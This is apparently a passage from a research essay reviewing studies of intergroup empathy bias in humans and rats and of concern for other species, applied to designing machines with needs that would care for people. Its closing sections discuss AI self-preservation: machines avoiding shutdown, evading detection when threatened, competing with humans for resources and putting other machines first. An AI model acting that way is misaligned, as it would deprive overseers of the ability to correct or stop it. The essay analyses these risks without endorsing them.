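Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, found clearer evidence of such pleasure in five experiments. They put people into teams and told them about good and bad things that had happened to members of either team, none of which affected the contest between the teams. When the teams were competing, people felt less sympathy for opponents than for teammates and took some pleasure in their opponents' misfortunes.

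To find out where the gap came from, the researchers included people who belonged to neither team. Compared with their feelings about these people, participants' feelings about their teammates were not unusually warm, so most of the gap came from antipathy towards opponents. Learning that the other team had fallen behind, or no longer posed a threat, didn't reduce the bias. This suggests that people weren't withholding sympathy only to protect themselves, since we would then expect it to return once they were safe.

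In the coupling formula, an agent with several partners needs a separate w for each, and any of these could be negative. Suppose the possessor and its partner both have High energy, and the possessor can give up its meal to make the partner's energy Low. If we look only one step ahead, as in the calculation about looking away, the possessor will do this whenever w is below about −0.11. Some of the Namibian herders likewise paid to destroy their partner's money. An agent of this kind would regulate its own energy as well as any other, so its needs alone don't determine whether it helps, ignores or harms a partner.

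Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe then examined which aspect of empathy best predicts how people treat outsiders. Their 2017 paper, *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, covers Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. In all three cases, people who felt more empathy for the outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to let them come to harm, while the reverse was true of people who felt more empathy for their own group.

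Both results held when the researchers controlled for how much empathic concern people felt in general. The gap between empathy for one's own group and for outsiders, which they call parochial empathy, therefore predicted behaviour towards outsiders better than general empathic concern did. These were surveys, so they can't show that the gap caused the behaviour. But they give little reason to expect that outsiders would benefit if people felt more empathy for those they already care about.

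### The size of the bias

The most recent meta-analysis, *Brain Functional Networks of Intergroup Empathy Bias* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025), combined 19 brain-imaging studies to find where in the brain the reported locations of the bias cluster. It found two clusters, in the left anterior insula and the medial prefrontal cortex. It did not measure how large the bias is.

*Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* describes four studies in which American and British participants reported more empathic concern for political allies than for opponents (r = 0.44). If the scores follow a bell curve, someone reading about an ally will feel more concern than someone reading about an opponent roughly 76 per cent of the time. The bias was larger among liberals (0.52) than among conservatives (0.36), which the researchers attribute to moral judgement. People may feel less sorry for an opponent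 because they think he is a bad person, no matter how easily he can be hurt.

The bias in how people act seems to be smaller. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) combined experiments in which people could give something up to benefit others, and found that they were 0.32 standard deviations more cooperative with members of their own group. By the same calculation, someone paired with a member of their own group will be more cooperative than someone paired with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because political opponents often dislike each other more than many of the groups in the cooperation experiments did.

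People cooperated more with their own group than with outsiders, by 0.42 standard deviations when each player's result depended on the others and by 0.19 when one person divided money. So people favour their own group partly because they expect its members to cooperate in return. The meta-analysis also found that people favoured their own group more than they punished outsiders. This seems to contradict Cikara's result, but her teams were competing, while many of the groups in these games were not in conflict.

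### Rats and unfamiliar strains

Rats show a similar bias, and experimenters can control whom a rat grows up with. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Peggy Mason and their colleagues showed that a rat will learn to open the door of a narrow tube to free a cagemate trapped inside. In their next experiments, published in 2014, albino rats also freed strangers of their own strain, but not strangers of a black-and-white strain they had never met.

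After an albino rat had shared a cage with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, it would free black-and-white strangers as well. Albino pups that the researchers gave to black-and-white mothers at birth grew up to free black-and-white strangers but not albino ones.

That result is hard to explain by self-simulation. A rat that used its own body as a model for understanding others should best understand rats whose bodies are most like its own. But whether a rat helped depended on which strain it had lived with. Critics have argued that rats open the door because they want company, not because they feel for the trapped rat. Even if the critics are right, the rats wanted the company of only some rats, and having the same needs as a trapped rat didn't make them want its company.

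In 2021 Ben-Ami Bartal's team compared activity across the rats' brains. Parts of the frontal and insular cortex were active whichever strain was trapped. The nucleus accumbens responded mainly when the trapped rat belonged to the helper's own strain, and it was more active in rats that helped. The rats may therefore have registered an outsider's distress without wanting to relieve it. If so, they would be a counterexample to the combined claim, since they were vulnerable, shared another's distress and did not help. But insula activity doesn't establish that rats or humans share another's distress. Accumbens activity is even harder to interpret, because in the Zurich study it was associated with refusing to help.

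### What moves the boundary

People can adopt a new group much faster than a rat does. For *(Not) part of the team*, researchers in South Africa assigned about 60 people to a team called the Eagles. The participants then felt much sorrier for an Eagle in pain than for a member of the rival Leopards. The team label accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in sympathy ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain. Because each person rated both teams, the effect looks larger than it would if separate groups of people had each rated one team.

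It is less clear whether new group memberships can override existing ones such as race. Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, put people on new mixed-race teams. The participants clearly identified with their teams, but their brains still responded more to pain in people of their own race, whichever team those people were on. *Racial bias in neural response for pain is modulated by minimal group* (2018) reports the opposite, with the right anterior insula responding more to teammates. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes an experiment by Sheng and Han in which Chinese participants responded more strongly to white faces in pain when those people were on their team. Paying attention to how much pain the person felt had the same effect.

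Living among another group seems to increase empathy for its members, as it did with the rats. *Racial bias in neural response to others' pain is reduced* (2015) examined Chinese students who had moved to Australia within the past five years. Those who had more everyday contact with people of the other race responded more to their pain, whether or not the contact was close. Ellwood (2022), in *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial*, describes white students who had spent 6 to 36 weeks in China and responded more to pain in Asian faces than in white ones. However, students who choose to study abroad may be unusually open to foreigners before they leave.

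Grit Hein avoided this problem by controlling who helped whom. For *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016), her team told participants they would receive painful shocks and that another person could give up money to spare them. For some participants, this person belonged to their own group, and for others, to an outgroup. Participants helped by an outsider later responded more strongly to the pain of a different member of the same outgroup. It took surprisingly few acts of help to produce this change, and it was larger in participants whose brains registered the help as more unexpected.

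This fits the view of Christov-Moore and his co-authors that care can grow out of dealings with a reliable partner. It also goes beyond that view, since the participants' concern extended to someone who had never helped them. But both groups of participants faced the same shocks and received the same amount of help, differing only in who helped them, so their vulnerability can't explain why only one group changed.

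Information about individuals can also reduce the bias. In the three experiments in *Minding the Gap*, people felt more empathy for members of their own invented group than for its competitors, but the difference shrank when they read a short description of each person. Descriptions of what the person was thinking or feeling reduced it most. Such descriptions seem to work by distracting readers from the person's group.

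Attempts to persuade people to feel more for outsiders have been less successful. In *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, some participants learned that empathy is unlimited, so feeling it for one person leaves no less for others. They then met a member of their own group and an outsider, and 86 per cent hugged each. In the control group, 84 per cent hugged the member of their own group but only 70 per cent hugged the outsider.

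However, *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* reports that short online messages of this kind changed people's beliefs about empathy but did not make them more empathic. Telling people that empathy is limited made them less empathic. *Failing Motivated Empathy Interventions*, an earlier version of the paper, covers four preregistered studies with 3,782 participants and includes measures of real donations as well as feelings. The larger sample makes this much stronger evidence than the hugging experiment, which had 174 participants, although meeting someone in person may affect people in ways that reading a message does not.

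### Exposure to violence in Israel

The research on war suggested that people who have suffered violence tend to favour their own group more. In *Is Exposure to Conflict-Related Violence Associated With Less Intergroup Empathy?*, Ruhrman, Pliskin and colleagues (2024) suspected that the effect depends on political views. They surveyed Jewish Israelis, some of whom had been injured, had lost someone close to them or had witnessed an attack. The table compares people who had more exposure to violence with people of similar political views who had less.

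| Participants | Person in trouble | Empathy of exposed people on the right | Empathy of exposed people on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 adults | A Palestinian couple facing illness or a financial crisis | Lower | Higher |
| 96 adults, 44 of them bereaved | A Palestinian man whose 14-year-old brother Israeli soldiers had shot dead | Lower | No difference |
| 520 adults | A Ukrainian refugee family | No significant difference | Higher, but not significantly |

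The largest difference was in the second study, where people on the right who had lost an immediate family member in the conflict scored 2.36 points lower than others on the right, on a scale from 1 to 6. On the left, people who weren't bereaved already scored about 5, so bereavement couldn't have raised scores much.

Ruhrman and colleagues pooled the three studies and found that exposure was associated with less empathy on the right (r = −0.22) and more on the left (r = 0.12). These figures probably overstate the association, because they appear to be based on regression slopes treated as correlations. Converting the reported test statistics to correlations gives about −0.13 on the right and 0.09 on the left. The increase on the left is less certain, since it was significant in only one of the three studies.

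Ruhrman and colleagues suggest that violence reminds people of death, which strengthens the views they already hold. They also describe how some people compete with the enemy over who has suffered more, so that sympathising with the other side would weaken their own claim, while others come to see both sides as victims of the same conflict. For instance, Liberians who had experienced more violence in their country's civil war later expressed more compassion for refugees from a former enemy group.

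The studies are correlational, and violence can change people's politics as well as their feelings. Someone who moves to the right after losing a brother in an attack counts as a bereaved person on the right. Those who stay on the left after such a loss may have had unusually strong sympathy for Palestinians to begin with. The same pattern could therefore appear even if violence never made anyone more empathic.

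The first study is perhaps the most damaging to Degree. Across the whole political range, people who had been exposed to more kinds of violence had neither more nor less empathy for the Palestinian couple. If Ruhrman and colleagues are right, the same injury can lead one person to sympathise with outsiders and another to turn away from them, depending on what they already believed.

### Whether empathy is a good moral guide

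The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that biases like these should make us stop relying on empathy to decide what is right. *Empathy and its discontents* (Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2017) summarises his case. By "empathy" he means experiencing what one thinks another person is experiencing, which is close to affective empathy. He objects that it focuses on single, identifiable people, favours one's own group, and can lead to cruelty, as when leaders use the suffering of a few victims to win support for a war. Bloom recommends compassion instead, together with moral principles and a calculation of costs and benefits.

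Bruneau's surveys support him on the second point, because people who felt more empathy for their own group were more willing to let outsiders come to harm. The surveys are also evidence against the view of Damasio's group, because a machine that shared feelings the way most people do would share some people's feelings much more than others'.

Jamil Zaki argues in reply that empathy is motivated. People avoid it when it would be painful or expensive and seek it when they want to be close to someone, so its limits depend on what they want and can change when that changes. The experiments on contact and on receiving help support him, since participants came to feel more for outsiders. But the failed online messages suggest that people's motives are hard to change by argument. Similarly, Batson's instruction to imagine the other person's feelings does little to raise concern above its usual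 level, though his instruction to stay objective reduces it.

Västfjäll and colleagues agree with Bloom that empathy is biased, but they think compassion is just as biased. People give more to one child with a name and a face than to many children, which Bloom treats as a fault of empathy. In Västfjäll and colleagues' experiments, the cause was that compassion fell as the number of children rose. The political studies support their view, because the bias there was in empathic concern, or compassion. Training may make compassion less partial, since Singer's trainees practised wishing happiness to people they found difficult, but her experiments didn't compare how they treated insiders and outsiders.

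Calculation doesn't automatically solve the problem either. People would rather save 20 lives out of 25 than 22 out of 300, because they focus on the proportion saved rather than the number. They would also rather help a few compatriots than a larger number of foreigners, which Västfjäll and colleagues attribute to a sense of responsibility rather than emotion. Some philosophers would say that people owe more to their compatriots, in which case this preference isn't a bias.

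Västfjäll and colleagues think emotion is still useful for getting people to act. In 2015 a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who had drowned, lying on a Turkish beach moved many people to give money to refugees. Someone who sets up a monthly donation after seeing such a photograph will probably keep paying it long after the feeling has gone, and the money will also reach refugees whose pictures never appeared in a newspaper.

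## Concern for other species, and a machine's concern for humans

The outsiders in most of these experiments were human. Other animals are more distant outsiders, but they too get hungry, feel pain and die. Humans have far more power over them than they have over humans, so our treatment of them is the nearest parallel to how a powerful machine with needs of its own might treat us. The parallel has one large flaw, which is that people can choose what sort of machine to build, while animals had no such choice about humans.

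### Choosing between photographs

In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed people pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including chimpanzees, beetles, scallops, oaks and humans. They analysed the answers of 2,347 European adults, who each judged 22 pairs. About half chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could better understand, which the researchers called empathy. The rest imagined that both organisms were in danger of dying and chose which to save, which the researchers called compassion. A species' score was the share of its pairs in which people picked it.

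Empathy and compassion scores were both lower for species whose ancestors separated from ours longer ago. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12, and compassion scores from 0.79 to 0.08. The decline levelled off for species that separated more than about 600 million years ago, though the margin of error is wide.

Every organism in the set, including the oak, has to keep its internal state within limits to survive, so having needs can't explain why people preferred some to others. Resemblance explains it better. Scallops scored about as low on empathy as plants and fungi, although scallops are more closely related to us. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people respond to features they recognise from their own bodies, such as a head. Self-simulation predicts this, since people who model others on themselves should find it harder when the others' bodies differ more from their own. But if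 self-simulation explains the pattern, it also limits Reach, because a robot's body may differ from ours far more than a chimpanzee's does.

The two scores correlated at 0.87 across species, even though different people supplied them. The tick and the oak were exceptions. Raters saved the tick less often than any other species, although they thought they understood it about as well as its relatives. They saved the oak more often than its low empathy score would suggest. Dislike of parasites may explain the tick, but the great white shark did fairly well, so danger to humans doesn't always count against an animal.

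These scores rank the species but don't measure how much anyone would do for them. The empathy question measured how well people thought they understood an organism, which is closer to cognitive than to affective empathy. Humans were one of the 52 species and no compassion score was above 0.79, so people let the human die in at least a fifth of the pairs that included one. The raters may have been unusually fond of animals, or may not have taken the choice seriously.

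### Humans against dogs, pigs and clever monkeys

Someone who saves a human before an animal may do so because humans are more intelligent, or just because they are human. Philosophers call the second attitude speciesism, which *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) defines as assigning different moral worth according to species. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,217 people in total, designed to separate the two motives. Most participants prioritized humans even over animals with equal or greater mental abilities. Intelligence also mattered, but less than species.

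Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, made the humans and animals equally vulnerable as well, as far as a story can. They told 307 adults and children in the United States and Spain that a magical snowfall had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them felt pain and emotion equally, and all could survive on their own. Participants then had to choose which of two individuals to save from sinking boats. Saving the person counted as −1, saving the monkey as 1 and being unable to decide as 0, which gave these averages:

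| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Clever person or even cleverer monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults clearly preferred the person when the monkey was equally clever, while children had a much weaker preference or none. If people cared about others according to how much they could suffer, every average would be near 0. So the result counts against Reach in adults, though the choices were only about imaginary monkeys.

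*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021) used an earlier, more realistic version of the task, in which 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults were asked about boats carrying humans, dogs or pigs.

| Choice | Group | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
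| One human or one dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| One human or one pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When choosing between one human and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. Sixty-one per cent is a clear majority, but well short of the "almost all adults" in the paper's abstract.

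Children and adults gave similar ratings of how much humans, dogs and pigs can suffer and how intelligent they are, so a lower opinion of animals' feelings doesn't explain why the adults favoured humans. Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn from their society, probably in adolescence, that humans matter far more than animals. They found no change between the ages of five and nine, so the shift would have to come later. Paruzel-Czachura (2024), in *Children value animals*, found a similar gap between children and adults in Poland.

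This gives some support to Reach, as does Avenanti's view that people respond to anyone's pain until they learn prejudice. Perhaps concern starts out broad and society narrows it. But children get no hungrier than adults and feel no more pain, so their needs can't explain why their concern is broader.

### Meat and the minds of animals

Most people believe that animals have some moral protection, but much less than humans, according to *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022). In one study it reviews, 918 people judged whether it would be right to kill 10 individuals to make a vaccine that would save 100 others of the same species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs, so people hesitated to sacrifice pigs even to save other pigs.

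People treat animals much more harshly. They slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive, and most are chickens. They do this mostly without hostility. Someone who eats a chicken sandwich needs food but could usually eat something else, and never sees the live bird.

In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) argue that people who like meat but dislike harming animals ease the conflict by seeing less mind in the animals they eat. They asked 66 meat-eating students in Australia to rate how much a cow and a sheep have each of 15 mental capacities, such as pain, fear and planning. One animal was on its way to a new paddock and the other to an abattoir. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students gave the animal going to the paddock an average of 4.30 and the one going to the abattoir 4.08.

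Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the experiment with 959 meat-eaters and found a slightly smaller difference (0.30 standard deviations, against 0.40 in the original). But in both experiments people always rated the animal bound for slaughter last, so they may have given it lower ratings simply because they were filling in the same form again.

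An earlier experiment, reported in Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian's *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), avoids this problem. People who had just eaten dried beef felt less obliged than people who had eaten dried nuts to show concern for animals.

Even if the effect is real, it is small, and the students still attributed considerable mental capacity to the animal that was going to be killed. Most of the gap between what people believe about animals and how they treat them must have other causes, such as habit, price and never having visited a slaughterhouse.

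The effect matters for machines because, like looking away, it would let a coupled agent stop being troubled by its partner's need without helping. A meat-eater who decides that cows don't feel much can look at a cow without being troubled. The agent in Yoshida and Man's program can't do this, because its decoder learns only from the agent's own states and gets no reward for seeing a contented partner. If engineers trained the decoder and the behaviour together for reward, they would be rewarding the machine for underestimating its partner's need.

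### Pets, rescues and welfare laws

People also care about other species and do a great deal for them. They pay for operations on elderly cats, run shelters for stray dogs and push stranded whales back into the sea. *Speciesism in everyday language* notes that some owners consider a dog or cat to be "like a person".

Shared needs are a poor explanation for concern for other species because they don't explain why people favour some animals over others. Dogs and pigs are equally distant relatives of ours and feel hunger and pain in much the same way. Yet children in the boat study clearly favoured humans over pigs but not over dogs.

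Appearance and familiarity explain more of our concern for other species. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* links baby-like features to how cute children find human and animal faces. This fits the view that concern for others grew out of parental care, as do cases of animals raising the young of another species. Miralles and colleagues mention wild capuchin monkeys that adopted a marmoset, and terns that raised a gull chick.

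Children in the boat study who regularly spent time with dogs valued dogs more than the other children did. On a scale where 0 means that dogs and humans count equally and about 15 means that humans always come first, they scored −2.26, while the others scored 2.40. Families who love dogs are more likely to have one, so contact may not be the cause, and the difference wasn't significant in a second, smaller study. Still, the result resembles the finding that rats freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain after living with a member of that strain.

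Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people distinguish between animals mainly by likeability when thinking emotionally and by moral status when thinking deliberately. They suggest that on reflection people give dogs and pigs roughly equal status but also put humans further ahead of both, so careful thought would not make people more generous to animals.

Laws offer better support for Reach, because some protect animals that few people find appealing. Since 2022, British law has recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, following a review of the evidence. Someone relying on self-simulation would have struggled to conclude that a crab can feel. But legal protection is uneven. The US federal law that requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them doesn't cover poultry, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans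 eat.

*Relationship between emotional intelligence and empathy towards humans and animals* says that public concern for animals has grown in recent decades, along with the belief that they can suffer. It attributes the change mostly to closer contact with pets and with animals in places such as zoos and sanctuaries. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, writes that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees once they learn what these animals can do. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* cites studies in which vegetarians and members of animal protection groups showed stronger empathic brain responses to animals than other people did.

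Human bodies have not become more fragile over those decades, and vegetarians need food as much as anyone. So concern for other species can grow a great deal while the needs of the people who feel it stay the same.

### What a machine would need

A machine's needs would depend on how engineers built it, but some candidates are fairly obvious.

| Machine's need | Nearest human need | Main difference |
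|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Food | A robot with a flat battery can start again after a month, but a person who has starved to death can't |
| A safe temperature | A body temperature near 37 degrees | Electronics mostly need cooling, and work well in rooms where people shiver |
| Intact parts | An intact body | A mechanic can fit a new motor in an hour, but people heal slowly and sometimes not at all |
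| Intact data | Memory | An engineer can copy a machine's data, but nobody can copy a person's memory |

Not all of these would make the machine vulnerable. A flat battery would do so only if it made recovery harder, as when a robot stops halfway to its charger. People also have needs with no obvious counterpart in the table, such as air, sleep and company. A machine that understood people only through its own states would have no basis for understanding suffocation or loneliness.

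Danziger's patients may have drawn on grief or exclusion to respond to pain they had never felt, which gives proponents a good reply. A machine might likewise use a signal that things are going badly for it, whatever the cause, and apply that signal to a person who is short of breath. But it would first have to recognise that things are going badly for the person, and a decoder trained on the machine's own expressions may not be able to do that.

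### Misreading a person

Yoshida and Man's two agents expressed their energy in the same way. The example below, which is not theirs, applies their formulas to invented numbers to show what could happen when a machine and a person express their energy differently.

Suppose there is a power cut in winter. A state s measures how well off the machine or the person is, where 0 is on target and −1 is fatal. For the machine, s is battery charge, and for the person, it is warmth. The machine displays 2s, so its decoder has learned to halve any displayed value. The person is less expressive and displays only 0.2s.

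The person is dangerously cold, at s = −0.8, and displays 0.2 × −0.8 = −0.16. The machine halves this and estimates s as −0.08, which would mean the person is only slightly chilly. In the version of the program with continuous energy levels, drive is the square of s, so the tenfold error in s becomes a hundredfold error in drive. The person's true drive is 0.64, but the machine's estimate is 0.0064.

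A generator now has one unit of energy left, which can raise either the machine's charge or the person's warmth by 0.1. The person's need counts half as much as the machine's own (w = 0.5), and we look only one step ahead.

| | Accurate reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated state of the person | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| Fall in the machine's drive if it warms the person | 0.075 | 0.00075 |
| Own shortfall above which it keeps the energy | 0.425 | 0.054 |

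With an accurate reading, the machine gives up the energy unless it is missing more than about 0.43 of its own charge. With the misreading, it keeps the energy once it is missing slightly more than 0.05, even though the person is close to death. Its coupling to the person then makes hardly any difference.

The misreading would do less harm if the machine were fully charged. It would still warm the person, because doing so would lower its drive a little. Something similar may explain why some of Yoshida and Man's coupled agents still helped when their decoders were untrained, although those agents also had to feed themselves. But misreading stopped the helping in Sanyal's program, so the simulations don't establish how accurate a machine's readings would have to be.

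Engineers could raise w from 0.5 to 50, which would cancel the error for this person. But people differ in how much they show what they feel. Anyone as expressive as the machine would then count for a hundred times too much, so the machine would give them too much attention and neglect more stoical people.

### Ways to extend a machine's concern to people

A better remedy is to teach the machine how people express themselves. It could compare faces with thermometer readings, or ask people how cold they are. This would probably work, since people have learned to recognise needs in animals that look nothing like them. But the machine's own states would no longer help it understand human ones, so an engineer could train a machine with no needs in the same way.

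Damasio's group could answer that reading others' feelings accurately gives a machine no reason to care about them. The boat study supports this answer, since children rated animals' feelings much as adults did but made different choices. But the coupling formula represents that reason as w, which the engineers also set.

Dependence might give a machine a reason to look after people without anyone having to install one. Machines need people to generate electricity, make spare parts and do repairs, so a vulnerable machine would have an interest in keeping those people well. Humans depend on other animals in a similar way, but this doesn't reliably protect the animals. A dairy farmer needs healthy cows and may be fond of them, but he usually sends them to slaughter when they stop giving enough milk. Dependence protects animals only while they are useful, and perhaps only in the respects that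 affect their usefulness, since a hen can lay plenty of eggs in a cage too small for her to spread her wings.

Unlike cows, people can bargain, go on strike or refuse to supply parts, which gives them an advantage at least while the machine still depends on them.

The most direct method is to design the coupling into the machine, so that harm to any human raises its drive. This is the only method the simulations support, and it doesn't rely on the machine discovering for itself that people matter. The designers would have to decide who counts as a partner and how much each partner counts. They would also need a measure of human welfare that the machine couldn't easily fake.

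It is also unclear what needs would add to such a design. One answer is that simpler methods produce only shallow concern. Crable reports that Lulla, who studies dark personality traits in language models, found it easy to prompt chatbots to behave like sociopaths, but when she prompted them to be very prosocial, they became only "kind of neutral". However, companies had already trained these models to behave well, so they may have had little room to improve. A prompt is also a much weaker intervention than building another being's need into a machine's goals.

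Dogs may be the most hopeful precedent. Miralles and colleagues left domestic species out of their photographs because human preferences have shaped those species. Over thousands of years people bred dogs that they found appealing and easy to live with, and dogs ended up with far more protection than most animals. People can't breed themselves to appeal to machines, but they can select machines that treat people well, which is more effective. The selection would have to test how a machine behaves when its own needs are at stake, because a machine whose needs are already met can treat people well without giving anything up.

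### Rival needs, self-protection and cheap repairs

A machine with needs might compete with people for electricity, cooling water, metals and land. Humans have wiped out many species without wishing them harm, by clearing forests for farmland. A machine without needs would also use electricity, and its owners might be just as greedy on its behalf, but it would have no reason of its own to keep electricity from people when there wasn't enough for both.

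People can also be a danger to a machine, since they can switch it off. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could simply encourage it to evade detection. A machine with almost any goal, whether or not it is vulnerable, has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. A drive to stay intact adds another reason, which remains after the task is finished. The tick's low score suggests that an agent can understand another creature reasonably well and still have little sympathy for it if the creature seems threatening.

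A machine might also learn the wrong lesson from human morality. In *Humans first*, many participants judged that members of every species should put their own species first. A machine that applied this rule to itself would put other machines first. If a machine more intelligent than us instead gave priority to greater mental abilities, as people partly do, it would rank us below itself, as we rank monkeys below ourselves. Some participants, however, thought that humans matter more no matter who is choosing. Engineers who wanted a machine to protect people would have to teach it that view, or at least that intelligence and kinship don't determine whose suffering counts.

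A different problem is that a machine that is easy to repair and copy is hardly vulnerable. Suppose a robot saves a copy of its data every night at midnight. If a lorry crushes it at noon, engineers can load the copy into a new body, and the robot loses twelve hours of memory.

If being crushed only delayed a machine, and it used its own experience as a model of ours, it might conclude that a crushed person had only been delayed too. Humans may make a milder form of this mistake. In the Vienna experiments, people who felt less pain themselves thought a stranger's shocks hurt less.

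Proponents could avoid this by forbidding copies and making some damage permanent, which Christov-Moore and his co-authors seem to require when they describe an agent that can "break permanently." The machine would then have a better model of what injury means to a person, but it would also have much more to lose if someone tried to switch it off.
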